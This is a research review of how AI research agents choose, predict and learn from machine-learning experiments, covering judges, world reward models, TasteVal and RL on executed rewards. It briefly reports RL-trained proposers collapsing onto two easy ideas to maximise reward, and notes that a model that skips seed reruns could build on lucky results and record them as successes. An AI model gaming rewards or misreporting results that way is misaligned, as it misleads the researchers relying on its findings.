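All of these rules are designed to find the best idea among the current candidates. A laboratory that wants to train a judge for thousands of later choices should often run experiments other than the ones these rules select. In the budget allocation example, 89 of the 100 runs go to two ideas. Testing 100 different ideas once each would teach a judge much more about ideas in general.

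An experiment that is nearly worthless for today's decision can be valuable for teaching. Suppose the expert is undecided about idea A, which is a one-off, so testing it is worth 0.28. Idea B has an expected loss of 1, so testing it is worth only 0.025. But if B is the first of 100 ideas that will all have the same true effect, one result informs 100 decisions and is worth 2.5. That value depends heavily on how similar the ideas are. If they share only half of the variance in their effects, it falls to about 0.05, and A is again the better experiment.

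*Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) studies a related problem, in which the best option varies from case to case and the goal is a rule for choosing it. It assumes that one can test any option on any kind of case. A laboratory can test only ideas that someone has already thought of, so it can't choose whatever features would make an idea most informative to test.

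An experiment's value for teaching could be scored as

N × (expected G after the run − G now)

where G is the average true effect of the ideas the judge would choose, and N is the number of later choices. This is much harder to compute than the knowledge gradient. It requires a forecast of what people will propose later, and good estimates of those ideas' true effects. It also requires retraining the judge for each possible result of each possible experiment. One of the judges described below took 33 GPU-hours to train. With 1,000 possible experiments and two results each, choosing a single experiment this way would take about 67,000 GPU-hours. The effect of one extra outcome on a large judge would also be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

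If the judge is a linear model with normally distributed errors, the amount an experiment reduces its uncertainty does not depend on the result, so a laboratory can calculate the reduction in advance without retraining the judge. For a language model, comparing whole policies for choosing experiments seems more practical. For example, a laboratory could train one judge on repeated tests of leading ideas and another on single tests of varied ideas.

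*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) uses a training method that can credit an experiment for improving later ones in the same project. A critic predicts how much further the best score will improve if the agent continues its research, and training credits each choice of investigation with what follows from it. The method doesn't count an experiment's value to other projects.

### Ideas that never get a result

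When a judge decides which ideas to run, the experiments reveal the bad ideas it accepted but not the good ideas it rejected, because nobody runs those. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In lending, for example, a bank sees whether people repay only if it gave them a loan.

An unlucky first result can then make a laboratory abandon a good type of idea permanently. Suppose a type has a true average effect of 0.5, individual ideas vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The first result is negative 36% of the time, so a laboratory that gave up on a type after one bad result would drop 36% of such types. It would keep testing bad types that started well, and would eventually discover that they are bad.

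Retraining a model on accepted ideas can make its judgment worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every accepted case is a success. Training on those cases pushes the model's parameter to the largest value allowed, because the data include no rejected cases to counter it. Old records are also a poor test of a new judge. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms that screen job applicants, had this problem because nobody knows how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done.

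The remedy is to run some rejected ideas at random and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of being run, as in the earlier correction for remeasured ideas. This requires extra experiments and makes the data noisier. Suppose a judge accepts 100 of 1,000 ideas. Running 1% of the rejected ideas adds only nine experiments, but each gets a weight of 100, so the 109 weighted results are only about as informative as results from 11 ideas drawn at random from the full 1,000. Running 10% adds 90 experiments and makes the results about as informative as 110 random draws, but it nearly doubles the number of runs. If 2% of the rejected ideas are good, nine random runs have a 17% chance of including at least one good idea, and 90 have an 84% chance.

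The longer a judge will be in use, the more of this testing is worthwhile. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows that the best policy for maximizing average reward over an unlimited future always keeps some chance of accepting, however bad past results have been. A laboratory that expects to replace its judge within a year has less reason to go that far. Concentrating the extra tests on ideas where the judge's confidence is low takes fewer runs, but only random testing will expose its high-confidence mistakes.

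### Choosing one of 15 candidates

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much a research agent gains from choosing its experiments more carefully. Their agent, AIRA-dojo, repeatedly takes its best program so far and writes a modified version. They had it write 15 versions each time and run only one. Qwen3.6-27B wrote the programs and also chose which one to run, using a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons with earlier programs and their scores as context. It had no extra training for either task.

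In a second version, an agent first spent about five minutes on pilot experiments, such as training the candidates on part of the data or for fewer epochs, and the judge then received the findings. Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 text and tabular tasks, giving the agent 24 hours on one H200 GPU for each task, with ten seeds. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent, and 1 is the best published result.

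| How the agent chose | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Judge reads the candidates | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Judge also sees pilot results | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Oracle runs all 15 and keeps the best | 0.748 | – |

The oracle is an upper bound because its extra runs do not count toward the 24 hours. Reading the candidates closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and reading them and running pilots closed about 70%. The pilots used some of the agent's 24 hours, so the version with pilots started slowly, but it finished ahead. The first judge's reading time did not count, but including it would lower that judge's score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

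The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either judge beat a run with random choice about 59% of the time, but the lower bounds of the 95% intervals are 50.7% and 50.2%, barely above chance. Neither interval measures the difference between the two judges.

Foster and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 recorded pairs of programs from other tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, accuracy was 64.7% from reading alone, 78.5% with five-minute pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. Pilots that left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation were less reliable, which is consistent with the evidence on low-fidelity runs.

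These recorded pairs also have a selective-outcome problem. The correct answer in each pair was the program whose later modifications reached the higher test score, but the original search had mostly modified programs that scored well early, so programs that started with low scores had fewer chances to lead to high ones. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on the full runs.

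### Replacing runs with calibrated predictions

A judge trained on experimental outcomes can replace many of the runs. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of machine learning programs, each labeled with the one that scored higher when run. They call this kind of judge a World Reward Model. On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the higher-scoring program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and between 53% and 62% for general-purpose language models.

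Many of the test programs and all 26 tasks also appeared in training. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, accuracy was 71.5%. In a small test on ten tasks, nine of them new, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgments and a general-purpose model in 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. No human expert took either test. ForeCritic therefore learned a good deal about familiar tasks from a few thousand outcomes, but there is much less evidence about new ones.

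Lee and colleagues also prove that however long a model reasons about how a program will run, it cannot beat the best possible choice based on the same code and task description. Reasoning can help a judge use the information it already has, but getting new evidence requires running code, even if only on part of the data. This is consistent with the rise from 64.7% to 78.5% when Foster and colleagues added short pilots.

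ForeCritic then replaced the usual method of choosing programs in three research agents on ten tasks. AIDE and ML-Master normally run every candidate, while ForeAgent uses a language model to choose which to run.

| Agent | Average time per task | Time with ForeCritic | Average score | Score with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 s | 725 s | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 s | 497 s | 0.616 | 0.609 |
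| ForeAgent | 4,111 s | 884 s | 0.527 | 0.607 |

The time savings are large, but the scores are hard to interpret because each task was run only once and the averages combine seven tasks where higher scores are better with three where lower scores are better.

ForeCritic's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning its choices are right about as often as it predicts. It gave a probability of at least 0.7 in 72% of the pairs and was right in 87% of those, which implies about 60% accuracy on the rest. An agent could run both programs when the probability is below 0.7. Lee and colleagues recommend doing so, or asking a person, but their experiments did not test this. With AIDE and ML-Master, the search ran only the final program. ForeAgent kept both programs after an uncertain comparison, but still ran only the top-ranked program at the end.

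Running the uncertain pairs may improve accuracy only modestly. In the larger collection these pairs came from, when both programs were run, the one with the better validation score also did better on the test data 72% of the time. If that also held for the uncertain pairs, overall accuracy would rise from 79% to about 83%, but both programs would have to be run in 28% of comparisons. The gain would probably be smaller, because pairs that are hard to judge from the code are likely to have similar scores.

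### How close these systems come to valuing information

The value of information from a test depends on both the calibrated probability that a program wins and the loss from choosing the wrong one. If a judge gives its preferred program probability p of winning, and choosing wrongly would lose L, a perfectly reliable test of both programs is worth (1 − p) × L. This is 0.006 when p = 0.7 and L = 0.02, and 0.010 when p = 0.95 and L = 0.2. A rule that tests only pairs with p below a fixed threshold between 0.7 and 0.95 would include the first test and exclude the second, more valuable one. ForeCritic does not estimate L, and its threshold does not depend on how long the programs take to run.

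The pilot system of Foster and colleagues comes closer to decision theory. Its planner is prompted to propose the most useful next experiment and to prefer experiments that could change the current ranking, and it may stop when another is unlikely to help. In the tests on recorded pairs, removing the planner's advice lowered accuracy, which is some evidence that the choice of pilot mattered. But the system calculates neither the chance of a change nor its value. It also cannot properly weigh the time an experiment takes, because the agent was told that it had 45 minutes when it had five. Foster and colleagues gave it the false limit because it otherwise left much of its time unused.

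*Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores an agent's proposed experiment by the expected reduction in uncertainty about competing explanations, divided by cost, and gives zero to anything over budget. This requires a list of explanations and the probability of each result under each one, which a model that forecasts experimental results might supply. Reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve a decision, since two explanations may lead to the same choice of optimizer. *CrashGym* (2026), which tests agents in simulated market crashes, instead measures how much experiments reduce the loss from the agent's final decision. It also proposes comparing agents against a good fixed schedule of experiments, to separate skill in choosing experiments from the benefit of having any results at all. The same comparison would be useful for the five-minute pilots.

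Both judges also choose the candidate that looks best. Neither picks some rejected candidates at random to run, and neither considers how useful a result would be for training a later judge. The simplest improvement to ForeCritic would be to have it predict the size of the score gap between two programs and the uncertainty of that prediction. The formula for one run would then give the value of testing them, and the agent could compare that value with the GPU-hours required.

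## Tests of models that predict experimental outcomes

Nobody compared ForeCritic with human experts. Other groups have tested models on outcomes from papers, leaderboards and their own experiments, and a few compared the models with experts. Models clearly can learn from such outcomes, but it is less certain that they learn anything an experienced researcher doesn't already know.

### Judges trained on published results

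Wen and colleagues took each pair of methods from a single AI conference paper, because separate papers may differ in their settings or data processing. A language model extracted the results and then described each method without mentioning the results. The team dropped pairs with fewer than three benchmarks and pairs in which each method won on the same number of benchmarks. The final set had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included a method published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1.

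The system searches for related earlier papers before it picks a winner. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the training pairs raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77.0%. The same training raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so training on outcomes may help most when a model already has a lot of knowledge about the field.

The scoring rule understates accuracy before training. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right method both times, so random guessing would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer with the order in, say, 20% of pairs, picking a method at random for those pairs would raise its accuracy from 52% to 62%. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from greater consistency rather than better judgment.

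*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same rule on 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, without training on this task, reached 61.1%. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores were about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of those two or three apart.

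The model's accuracy on new material varies by test. One version of the model scored 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues without retraining. On 705 pairs from leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, five trained versions of the model scored 41% to 49%, a sixth scored 29%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. The second test includes near-ties, which the training data left out, so it is harder as well as less familiar.

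### What published labels contain

Pairing methods from the same paper doesn't remove the bias from unequal tuning. A judge could do well just by identifying the method the paper proposed. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method won, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on this shortcut. They also had a language model suggest 289 other features the system might rely on, such as how specialized a method is. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so such features probably explain some of the system's accuracy, but not most of it. These checks don't show whether the labels would stay the same after retuning, which reversed the published ranking of the LSTM and newer designs.

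The two methods in a leaderboard pair also usually come from different papers, so one may win because it was built on a larger model. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. The justification in one version's output was sometimes that a method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

Extraction errors add ordinary label noise. When annotators rechecked samples of Wen and colleagues' test set, they found wrong labels in 11% of the first sample and 2.5% of the last. Nobody checked the training pairs by hand. If 11% of those labels are wrong at random, the 6,000 training pairs are equivalent to about 3,650 correctly labeled ones.

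The best check on author bias uses 33 unpublished comparisons between a new prompting idea and its baseline, run by researchers who had not proposed the ideas. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%. The result is encouraging, but the interval includes 50%, so the system could still be guessing. Because new ideas often fail, always picking the baseline could also score well, so the result also needs to be compared with the accuracy of that strategy.

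### The comparison with 25 experts

The 45 pairs on which specialists did no better than chance came from Wen and colleagues' test set. The specialists were 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic. The system picked the better method in 29 pairs (64.4%), and the specialists' majority vote did so in 22 (48.9%). The gap of 15.6 points has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. A conventional test would need about 160 pairs to detect a gap this large.

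Counting only the best expert on each topic gives 60.0%, which the paper treats as a ceiling on human performance. But it chose those experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best score would average about 69%. The 60.0% is therefore not evidence that some of the experts had real skill, and it is a poor guide to how well a good expert could do.

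The experts agreed with each other more often than chance would predict. On average, 75.1% of individual answers matched the majority vote, compared with about 69% expected if groups of five answered by tossing coins. But their shared opinions did not help them pick winners on these pairs.

The comparison was harder on the system in one way, because the system had to give the right answer in both orders, while the experts answered only once. The result suggests that a judge can learn something from outcomes about choosing between respectable methods, where experts seem to know little. The comparison did not test whether the system can match experts at rejecting bad proposals.

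Experts also find outcomes hard to predict in other sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, language models predicted 14% to 26% of outcomes correctly and domain experts about 20%.

### Predictions without recorded outcomes

Measuring what training on outcomes adds requires knowing how well a model predicts without it. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 18,438 program pairs from 895 programs that AI agents wrote for 26 tasks. ForeCritic's developers later used this collection. DeepSeek-V3.2, with no training on these outcomes, picked the program with the better test score 61.5% of the time. Always picking the more complicated program was right 50.8% of the time.

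Given two programs and a written description of the data, the model picked the better program 61.3% of the time without running either. Its accuracy was 56.7% without the description. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores is right about 72% of the time, so the model's advantage over guessing was about half as large. The model was less useful for longer lists. With five programs to rank, it put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The only comparison with people was a single competition in which they preferred a complex neural network and the model correctly chose a simpler method.

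Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the size of an effect. Three models wrote and coded 288 changes to programs for eight small competition tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores. On the 269 usable changes, Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half of their variance with the outcomes. Each change ran only once, so some of the remaining variance in the outcomes is noise that nobody could have predicted.

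The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Well-calibrated forecasts would also show this pattern, because any forecaster with incomplete knowledge should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes. If forecasts are well calibrated, a line that predicts the forecast from the outcome has a slope equal to R². For Opus 5.5, the slope was 0.61, higher than its R² of 0.49. Fitting the line in the other direction gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, so the actual changes were on average only about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted, and its forecasts should be made slightly smaller.

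The choice of coder mattered less here than it did for the GRPO ideas that GPT-5 often failed to implement. Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each coded the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The ideas were small and usually specified exact settings, which makes them easier to code consistently.

### Putting past experiments in the prompt

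A model can also use recorded outcomes in its prompt, without retraining. Wang and colleagues did this with their 2,653 records from nine research settings, which cover pretraining, later training and faster inference. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each untested change, first without records and then with records from the same setting. For the three settings with a noise estimate, the last column shows how many runs a forecast is worth, using the earlier calculation.

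| Setting | Records in prompt | Rank correlation, without and with records | Forecast's worth in runs, without and with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46, 0.78 | – |
| Training in mathematics | 180 | 0.43, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48, 0.62 | – |
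| Faster inference | 457 | 0.54, 0.88 | 0.001, 0.13 |

The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, averaged about 0.60 with the same records, so the language model was also using knowledge that was not in them. In the first setting, records also mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest of 13 models had a correlation of 0.64 with records, higher than the best model's 0.62 without them.

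The forecasts were still less accurate than a single run, but each cost about $0.40, compared with about $110 for an average experiment in the mathematics setting. At those prices, a forecast worth a third of a run is good value, although producing the 180 records took about 6,700 H100-hours.

The coding result suggests that a few dozen outcomes can be useful. With 34 records, the language model's average error fell from 6.0 to 4.2 percentage points, and its rank correlation rose by 0.14. Ridge regression on the same records reached a rank correlation of 0.48, which the language model had matched without any records. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the evidence comes from one split of the data, with 115 test experiments. The 34 records took about 14,000 H100-hours to produce because each experiment was large.

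Records from other settings helped less. With 244 records from four other pretraining settings, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero in two of the five settings. When the model chose three of 16 candidates, these records reduced the average shortfall relative to the best candidate from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte. Both figures are below the seed noise of about 0.005, so the practical benefit in a single round was small.

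An experiment's outcome is measured against a particular baseline, so records from other settings can mislead a judge that doesn't know what the baseline was. Changes involving the Muon optimizer had mostly helped in the other settings, so a method that copies the results of the most similar experiments predicted that a Muon variant would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant actually made it worse by 0.036. Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, and the language model predicted, even without records, that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

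All the pretraining models had fewer than 200 million parameters. The experiments show that lessons can transfer between recipes and codebases of similar scale, but provide no evidence about transfer to much larger models. The experiments also included no human comparison. The forecast without records is only a rough substitute for an expert prior, since a researcher who had worked in one of these settings would remember many of its results.

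Records can also become outdated. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained another model to propose ideas that such a judge rated highly. When the set of records stayed fixed, the judge eventually ranked the new proposals less accurately than random guessing would.

Public training logs are a much cheaper source of outcomes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues had models forecast 682 training runs after seeing the first 20% of each. Adding related runs to the prompt reduced the error in predicted loss curves by 39%. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on public logs matched the best general-purpose model on these curves. But a curve-fitting program given no description of the experiments did almost as well, so much of this skill is extrapolating from the start of the curve. None of the methods reliably predicted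 which runs would fail.

### Predicting the next result in a project

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models could predict validation scores during a research project. They used 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and some by models, from 120 runs on four tasks. They gave the predictor the earlier experiments in the run, with their scores, and a description of the next experiment.

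Scores on different tasks have different units, so the prediction error is divided by the average size of the change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52. They changed by 0.04 and then 0.02, an average of 0.03. If a model predicts 0.55 for the next experiment and the result is 0.565, the scaled error is 0.015/0.03 = 0.5. Scaled errors above 2 count as 2, so that a few very bad predictions don't dominate the average.

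Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.608. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new training seeds to estimate how much error is unavoidable because results vary by chance. A forecaster who knew the true average for every experiment would still have an error of about 0.211.

They report that models have closed half the gap between these two figures, which means an error of about 0.41, not that half of the predictions were right. Predicting the best score so far is a slightly better simple rule, with an error of 0.561, and the models have closed about 43% of the gap measured from there. But the reruns did not include variation in how the Coder implements an experiment. If including it raised the minimum error to 0.25, the models would have closed about 55% of the original gap. Nobody asked the human experts to make the same predictions, so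 the test does not show whether models forecast better than the experts do.

### Outperforming experts in complete projects

The main TasteVal experiment included 24 human experts, with at least two attempting each of the eight tasks. They had the same 40 H100-hour limit and fixed coding agent as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt.

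The compute multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is the best evidence so far that a model can exceed experts at choosing and interpreting experiments. Its 95% interval excludes 1, but the interval for the next-best model, Fable 5.1, does not. The intervals are wide mainly because results differed between tasks, often by orders of magnitude. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so the model might do better still with an equal budget.

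The tasks gave quick, reliable feedback, which may have favored the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the tasks with the scoring method hidden.

The experts still had a clear advantage in handling noise. In the transcripts the team reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This probably did little harm on tasks designed to have low noise, but on noisier tasks it could lead a model to build on lucky results and record them as successes.

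TasteVal shows that a model can beat experts on these tasks, but not how Opus 5.5 gained that ability. It could have come from training on experimental outcomes, reading papers, or general improvements in reasoning. TasteVal also does not show how many outcomes a model must be trained on to beat experts.

### Which designs can show an advantage over experts

| Test | Outcomes the model could use | What it had to predict or do | Human comparison |
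|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 6,000 published pairs, through fine-tuning | Pick the better method | 25 experts, 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | 10,619 leaderboard pairs, through fine-tuning | Pick the better method | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | None | Pick the better program | One example |
| Bansal and colleagues | None | Predict the new score | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 34 to 536 records from the same setting, in the prompt | Predict the gain | None |
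| Jaffe and Sherburn, prediction test | Earlier results in the project, in the prompt | Predict the next score | None |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, main test | Results of its own experiments | Carry out the project | 24 experts, eight tasks |

Putting records of experimental outcomes in the prompt isolates their effect, because the same model can make each forecast with and without them. Fine-tuning can use more outcomes than fit in a prompt, but it also changes how consistently a model answers. Comparing the fine-tuned judge with one trained on shuffled outcomes would separate this change from the effect of learning from the outcomes. A judge trained on citations cannot be used to measure that effect, since its training includes no experimental outcomes.

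Predicting which of two ideas will do better is easier than predicting how well each will do. Foster and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because their early attempts to forecast absolute scores were unreliable. They also dropped pairs with nearly equal results, which reduces label noise but makes the test easier than many real decisions. Predictions of magnitude are more useful for comparing a judge with an expert prior. If both predict the size of each gain, researchers can compare their errors with each other and with the noise of a single run, and can use the same predictions to rank ideas.

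Published results are suitable for testing choices between respectable methods, but they leave out most of the failures that experts help a laboratory avoid. Complete records include those failures, but they can make a judge look better than it would be in practice, because much of its overall score could come from rejecting ideas that any expert would reject. If results follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.77 over all candidates falls to about 0.45 among the best tenth, and a correlation of 0.51 falls to about 0.24. Complete records would still help with the harder choices among the best candidates.

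A direct test would have experts and a judge predict the gains of the same new experiments before anyone ran them. TasteVal came close, because its experts described every experiment in advance. Asking them for an expected score too would have taken little extra time and provided expert forecasts to compare with the models'.

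## Trials of agents trained on executed experiments

The prediction tests mostly used previously collected outcomes. Several groups have instead run experiments proposed by a model, using the results to guide or train it as it went along.

### Search and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Si and colleagues built an automated executor that takes a batch of written ideas and returns a score for each. One server turns the ideas into code, a scheduler finds free GPUs, and workers run the experiments and save the logs. The team used the executor first to guide a search and then to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

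The model's parameters stay fixed during the search, so it learns from earlier results only by reading them. The first batch consists of new ideas. In later batches, the model either sees ideas that beat the baseline and tries to combine their strengths, or sees a random sample of earlier ideas and tries to propose something different. The split starts even and shifts toward combining. Each search ran for ten batches, with 50 ideas per batch on the GRPO task and 80 on the pretraining task.

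| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy is the best entry from students in a Stanford course, who had the same training time, and the 2.1 minutes is the record in a public speed competition. The search therefore matched good students on one task but fell far short of experts on the other. It did make use of its results, since with GPT-5, three batches of search found a better pretraining recipe than 240 independent ideas did. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better recipes. Sonnet's winning recipe for mathematics, found within its first 150 ideas, replaced GRPO's objective with a simpler policy gradient and tuned the settings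 around it.

For reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-30B, on 256 ideas per step for the GRPO task and 128 for the pretraining task. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps on the GRPO task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps on the pretraining task. The best reward in each step fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The higher averages may not reflect better ideas. Failed runs count as zero, so learning to propose code that runs could account for the whole improvement. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, a rise in the completion rate from 53% to 71% on the GRPO task and from 63% to 80% on pretraining would produce the same averages.

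### Why training settled on two ideas

By the end of the pretraining run, 119 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes. One swapped the type of normalization layer, and the other averaged the model's parameters over recent checkpoints. Averaging parameters is a reasonable idea, and the best recipe from the search also used it.

The zero reward for failures probably explains why training favored easy ideas. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run, and the model's reasoning quickly became shorter. When Si and colleagues added a reward for length, the reasoning stopped shrinking but the total reward did not rise, so short reasoning was probably more a symptom than a cause.

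The model kept repeating itself because it was trained to maximize average reward on a single prompt, not because of the zero reward. Each task had one prompt, which contained the baseline code and asked for an improvement, so the highest possible average came from giving the highest-reward answer every time. A best-of-k objective or a variety of starting programs would have put less pressure on the model to repeat itself. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier ideas and their results to the prompt, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first steps.

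The starting model also matters, since it already proposed one of the same two changes in 51 of its first 128 ideas. In another short trial, a penalty for resembling earlier ideas kept the proposals varied but did not clearly improve the rewards. More variety is not enough if none of the ideas are very good. The search used stronger models, so its better results are not evidence that search learns from outcomes better than reinforcement learning does.

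No one has properly tested any of these explanations. Doing so would require changing one factor at a time and repeating the training, which would take a lot of compute, since the pretraining run alone used about 29,000 GPU-hours.

### Replacing most runs with predictions

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) reduced this expense with a method called World Model RL (WMRL), which executes only a small share of the proposals. They trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 45 data science competitions. For most attempts, an untrained copy of the same model read the agent's program and predicted its score. The system executed at least one of the eight groups of attempts in each training step, or about 10% of groups overall by the paper's count.

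They write a predicted score as the true score plus a bias b, which would remain after averaging many predictions of the same program, and random noise ξ. After T updates with step size γ, the expected gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score is at most

(1 − γμ/4)^T × Δ₀ + O(M²B²) + O(γV)

Here Δ₀ is the initial gap, μ describes how steeply the score improves away from the optimum, M is the limit on the gradient's size, and B is the largest bias. V is the variance of an update. It equals (1 + cσ²) times the variance with real scores, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c is a constant. Enough training removes the first term, and smaller steps reduce the third. Neither can remove the bias term, because it doesn't contain T or γ.

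The bound assumes that the agent can't get stuck at a poor solution, but a language model probably can. The bound is more useful for showing how the two errors behave than for predicting a final score.

To correct the bias, the system compares predicted and real scores in the executed groups and fits a curve that never decreases. Suppose that programs with predicted scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have average real scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, with equal numbers of programs at each level. The fitted curve gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. It shrinks exaggerated differences and gives the middle two levels the same score, because the predictions had them in the wrong order. The system makes no correction until it has 200 pairs of scores, then refits the curve after every 64 new pairs.

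The proof that this removes the bias relies on the strong assumption that the bias depends only on a program's true score, so two equally good programs must have the same bias. A predictor that overrates neural networks and underrates simpler methods violates this assumption, and this kind of systematic error does the most harm to a judge. The correction cannot repair it, because a curve that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two predictions.

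To reduce the effect of noise, the system gives executed groups more weight, equal to 1 + η²/η₀², where η² is the current squared error of the corrected predictions and η₀² is its value after a warm-up period. The weight therefore starts at 2 and rises if the predictions get worse. With both corrections, the bound's bias term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, and its variance term is lower than with either kind of reward alone.

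Yang and colleagues say that if predictions became useless, training would come to rely on the executed groups. But their implementation caps an executed group's weight at 4. If one group in eight were executed, it would contribute at most 4/11, or 36%, of the total weight, and the useless predictions would still supply the rest.

The table gives each agent's average leaderboard percentile on 14 competitions that it had not trained on.

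| Training reward | GPU-hours, 4B | Score, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B | Score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real execution | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

WMRL used 3.1 and 3.4 times less compute than real execution. It also scored higher on these competitions and on a second benchmark of 60 tasks, but the scores are averages over eight attempts per task and do not measure variation between training runs. The corrections seem to matter, since mixing real and predicted rewards without them gave scores of 13.5 and 16.8, both below real execution.

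At both sizes, predictions alone, from a model with no new information about the results, gave 71% of the improvement that real execution gave. The agents may therefore have learned largely how to write programs that run and produce a valid submission. An untrained model can recognize such programs from their code, so only the remaining improvement is evidence of learning from outcomes.

Most other work of this kind also concerns data science competitions and similar engineering tasks. *MLExpert* (2026) describes several such projects and says that they mainly train single steps or separate parts of a larger system, while its own method trains decisions over many turns.

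### Updating the predictor with new outcomes

A predictor that can read individual results can correct mistakes about particular kinds of ideas. Lin and colleagues used such a predictor to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to language-model training recipes. GPT-6 Sol predicted the gain from each proposal, with records of real experiments in its prompt. The prompt initially held 100 records. At each of three points during training, the team ran 31 to 38 of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly and added the results, bringing the total to 200.

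Those 200 experiments were the basis for rewards on about 24,600 proposals. The real runs averaged 13.8 B200 GPU-hours each, so executing every proposal would have taken about 340,000 GPU-hours.

Lin and colleagues' setup also differed from Si and colleagues' in several ways. They trained on 40 tasks instead of one prompt, and each prompt could include the results of earlier experiments. Repeated proposals scored below every valid new one, and less common types of change earned a bonus. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell which mattered most, but the result shows that training need not end with the model repeating a few ideas.

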